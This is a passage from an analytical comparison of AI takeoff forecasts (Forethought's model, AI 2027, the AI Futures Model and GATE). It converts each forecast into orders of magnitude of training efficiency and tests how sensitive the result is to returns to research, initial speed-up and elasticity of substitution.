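| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.83 | 2.0 | 1 (as in Forethought's model) | 5.3 |

With an r of 3.6, software reaches its limits after about eight months, so the 13 OOMs are all the improvement available.

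Either the initial speed-up or r can decide the outcome alone, but the outcome is more sensitive to small changes in r. Raising the initial speed-up by 10% adds 0.3 OOMs to the median run, while raising r by 10% adds 1.3. A higher initial speed-up shortens every doubling by the same proportion, whereas a higher r makes each doubling shorter relative to the one before, so its effect builds up over more than 30 doublings.

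The initial speed-up that a company needs therefore depends heavily on r. The following table keeps the other inputs at their medians.

| r at the start | Initial speed-up needed for five OOMs in the first year | Share of Forethought's range that is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 65 | None |
| 1.0 | 15 | 26% |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 54% |
| 2.0 | 2.7 | 89% |
| 3.6 | 1.8 | All |

Forethought's adjustments give an r of 0.8 if holding compute fixed halves r. With that r and the median initial speed-up, software gains 2.6 orders of magnitude in the first year.

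With an r of 1 and no limits on software, a speed-up of 8.3 would be enough for five orders of magnitude in a year. The table gives 15 because Forethought's model lowers r from the first doubling onwards.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, has a large effect because it changes r. The calculation keeps the initial speed-up at 8 and lets the weight of labour fall as AI labour becomes more abundant. At a σ of 0.95, r is slightly below 1 just after the initial jump, and software gains 3.1 OOMs in a year. At 0.9, it gains 2.4. Davidson considered values from 0.83 to 1 plausible, and almost all of that range gives less than five OOMs in a year when the other parameters are at their medians. A lower σ would probably also reduce the initial speed-up, which would make the gains even smaller.

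### AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* forecast, cumulative effort doubles 3.7 times, from about ten years of human work when AI matches a leading company's median researcher to about 129 years at superintelligence.

At the two values of r that Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred, 2.3 and about 4, these doublings of effort increase the value of an AI researcher's work by 2.6 to 4.4 orders of magnitude. This increase differs from a gain in training efficiency, which can multiply the value of the researcher's work by a larger or smaller factor than the efficiency gain itself.

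Applying Forethought's two-to-one exchange rate directly gives 1.3 to 2.2 OOMs of training efficiency, well short of the threshold.

But Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the value of labour by how much it speeds up research, while Forethought measures it in equivalent copies of the old AI. Many extra copies speed up research only a little. With Forethought's median λα of 0.3, doubling the speed of research takes 3.3 doublings of labour. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to between 4.3 and 7.4 OOMs, which includes the threshold.

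Forethought's third conversion was based on how researchers rank. Forethought assumed that the median researcher at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world, so the step from median to best is a 1,000-fold improvement in rank. The superintelligent AI researcher is two more such steps above the best person, which is a million-fold improvement. Forethought put the best person about 100-fold above ASARA, which matches only the average employee. Going from ASARA to the superintelligent researcher is therefore a 100-million-fold improvement in rank. Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that an improvement of that size takes about six OOMs of effective compute.

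On that basis, *AI 2027* forecasts six years' worth of progress in eight months, which is faster than the threshold requires. If reaching superintelligence takes another four years' worth, the forecast fits ten years of progress into its median takeoff of 13 months. Forethought concluded, "very roughly and tentatively", that its model implies about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than *AI 2027*'s median.

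The same forecast can therefore mean anything from 1.3 to 10 orders of magnitude. The ranking method probably best fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's focus on capability. But it assumes that a 1,000-fold improvement in rank is as hard beyond the best human as within the human range, and nobody has data on whether that is true.

### The AI Futures Model and GATE

The AI Futures Model is easier to convert in one respect, because it links research taste directly to effective compute. At Lifland's median settings, going from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's takes 2.3 orders of magnitude of software efficiency.

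The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as two such steps beyond the best person, measured in standard deviations. Going from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one would therefore take about 4.6 OOMs. Making that transition within a year on fixed hardware would come close to the 5-OOM threshold.

The published forecasts don't include a probability of five orders of magnitude of progress in a year. The model's 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year includes growth in compute and covers a longer stretch of progress. In 38% of simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, but that isn't the probability either, because it leaves out the starting pace.

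The exponents do show how high that pace would have to be. In the median case, if only taste improves, each OOM of software progress slows further progress by about 14%, so after five OOMs software improves at 46% of its starting pace. If training efficiency doubled every six months before automation, AI would have to make progress about 12.5 times as fast at the start to gain five OOMs in a year. In Forethought's median run, the required initial speedup is only 7.2 times.

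The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts automated coding slightly earlier than before. The earlier date doesn't help with the conversion, because it doesn't specify how large the gain in software would be.

Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation would speed up software progress without a software explosion. It assumes that compute for training and running AI keeps growing exponentially, so its results can't be compared directly with a threshold that assumes fixed hardware.

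By default, GATE caps software gains at four orders of magnitude (OOMs), so it can't produce five in a year. With the documentation's values, software gains 0.3 OOMs in the first year if the world spends $5 billion on software research, and 0.8 if it spends $20 trillion. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median parameters give artificial general intelligence in 2034, but that date is not an estimate of how fast software would improve afterwards.

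### The results side by side

| Model | Published result | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, all runs | 57% chance of three years of progress in one year, 18% of ten | Five OOMs in a year in roughly 40 to 57% of runs |
| Forethought, median inputs | r of 1.2 and an initial speed-up of 8 | 4.9 to 5.3 OOMs in a year |
| *AI 2027*, median | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in 13 months | 1.3 to 10 OOMs in 13 months, depending on the conversion |
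| AI Futures Model | 26% chance of automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, with growing compute | No conversion possible |
| GATE, default settings | Most tasks automatable within two decades | 0.3 to 0.8 OOMs in the first year, 4 at most |
| Chan and colleagues' example | Software progress ten times as fast after 17 months | 1.1 OOMs in the first year |

Chan and colleagues' example gives a low figure because it starts at today's pace, not because the feedback is weak. GATE's figures are low mainly because research in the model depends on money.

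The rows of this table are therefore not independent estimates of one quantity, and averaging them would be a mistake. Only Forethought's simulation both models this question on fixed hardware and gives a probability that we can convert with little guesswork. Its result still depends on its inputs, and its assumption that σ is exactly 1 especially favours a large explosion.

### Which parameters matter most

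Whether a model reaches five OOMs in a year depends most on r and the initial speed-up. The range for each includes values that clearly fall short and values that clearly succeed, and a high value of one can make up for a middling value of the other. The elasticity of substitution is also among the most important parameters because it affects both. Forethought's simulation leaves out uncertainty about this elasticity, so its probabilities look more certain than the evidence allows.

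The distance to the limits matters less near the threshold. Moving the limits from 6 to 16 years away changes the median run by about two orders of magnitude, while varying the initial speed-up changes it by more than six and varying r changes it by about twelve.

For larger explosions, r and the distance to the limits matter most. Ten years of overall progress take 80 doublings of software, which is impossible in the 40% of Forethought's runs where the limits are less than ten years away. Even with a 32-fold initial speed-up and limits 16 years away, software gains only about 8.5 years of overall progress in the first year if r is at its median. If r is 3.6, a twofold speed-up is enough to cross five orders of magnitude in about 11 months, and software comes close to its limits within another month.

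Retraining adds little to the spread in Forethought's version, but it could matter much more if the first training runs after automation are still slow. The value of λα hardly changes the median run because r is close to 1 there, so progress neither speeds up nor slows down much at first.

The baseline pace affects every model. Shortening the doubling time of training efficiency from nine months to 4.5 months adds more than two orders of magnitude to the median run.

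The choice of unit can change the result even more. Five OOMs of Forethought's software level are only 2.5 OOMs of training efficiency, and the median run gains that much in about five months. A reader who mistook software level for training efficiency would think the run reached the threshold in less than half the actual time.

Forethought's conversion between training efficiency and labour also needs testing. Greenblatt estimated that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Forethought treats a million-fold gain in training efficiency as equivalent to 12 orders of magnitude more labour. The increases in number and speed account for only about four of those, so the researchers' greater ability would have to be equivalent to multiplying their number by about 100 million.
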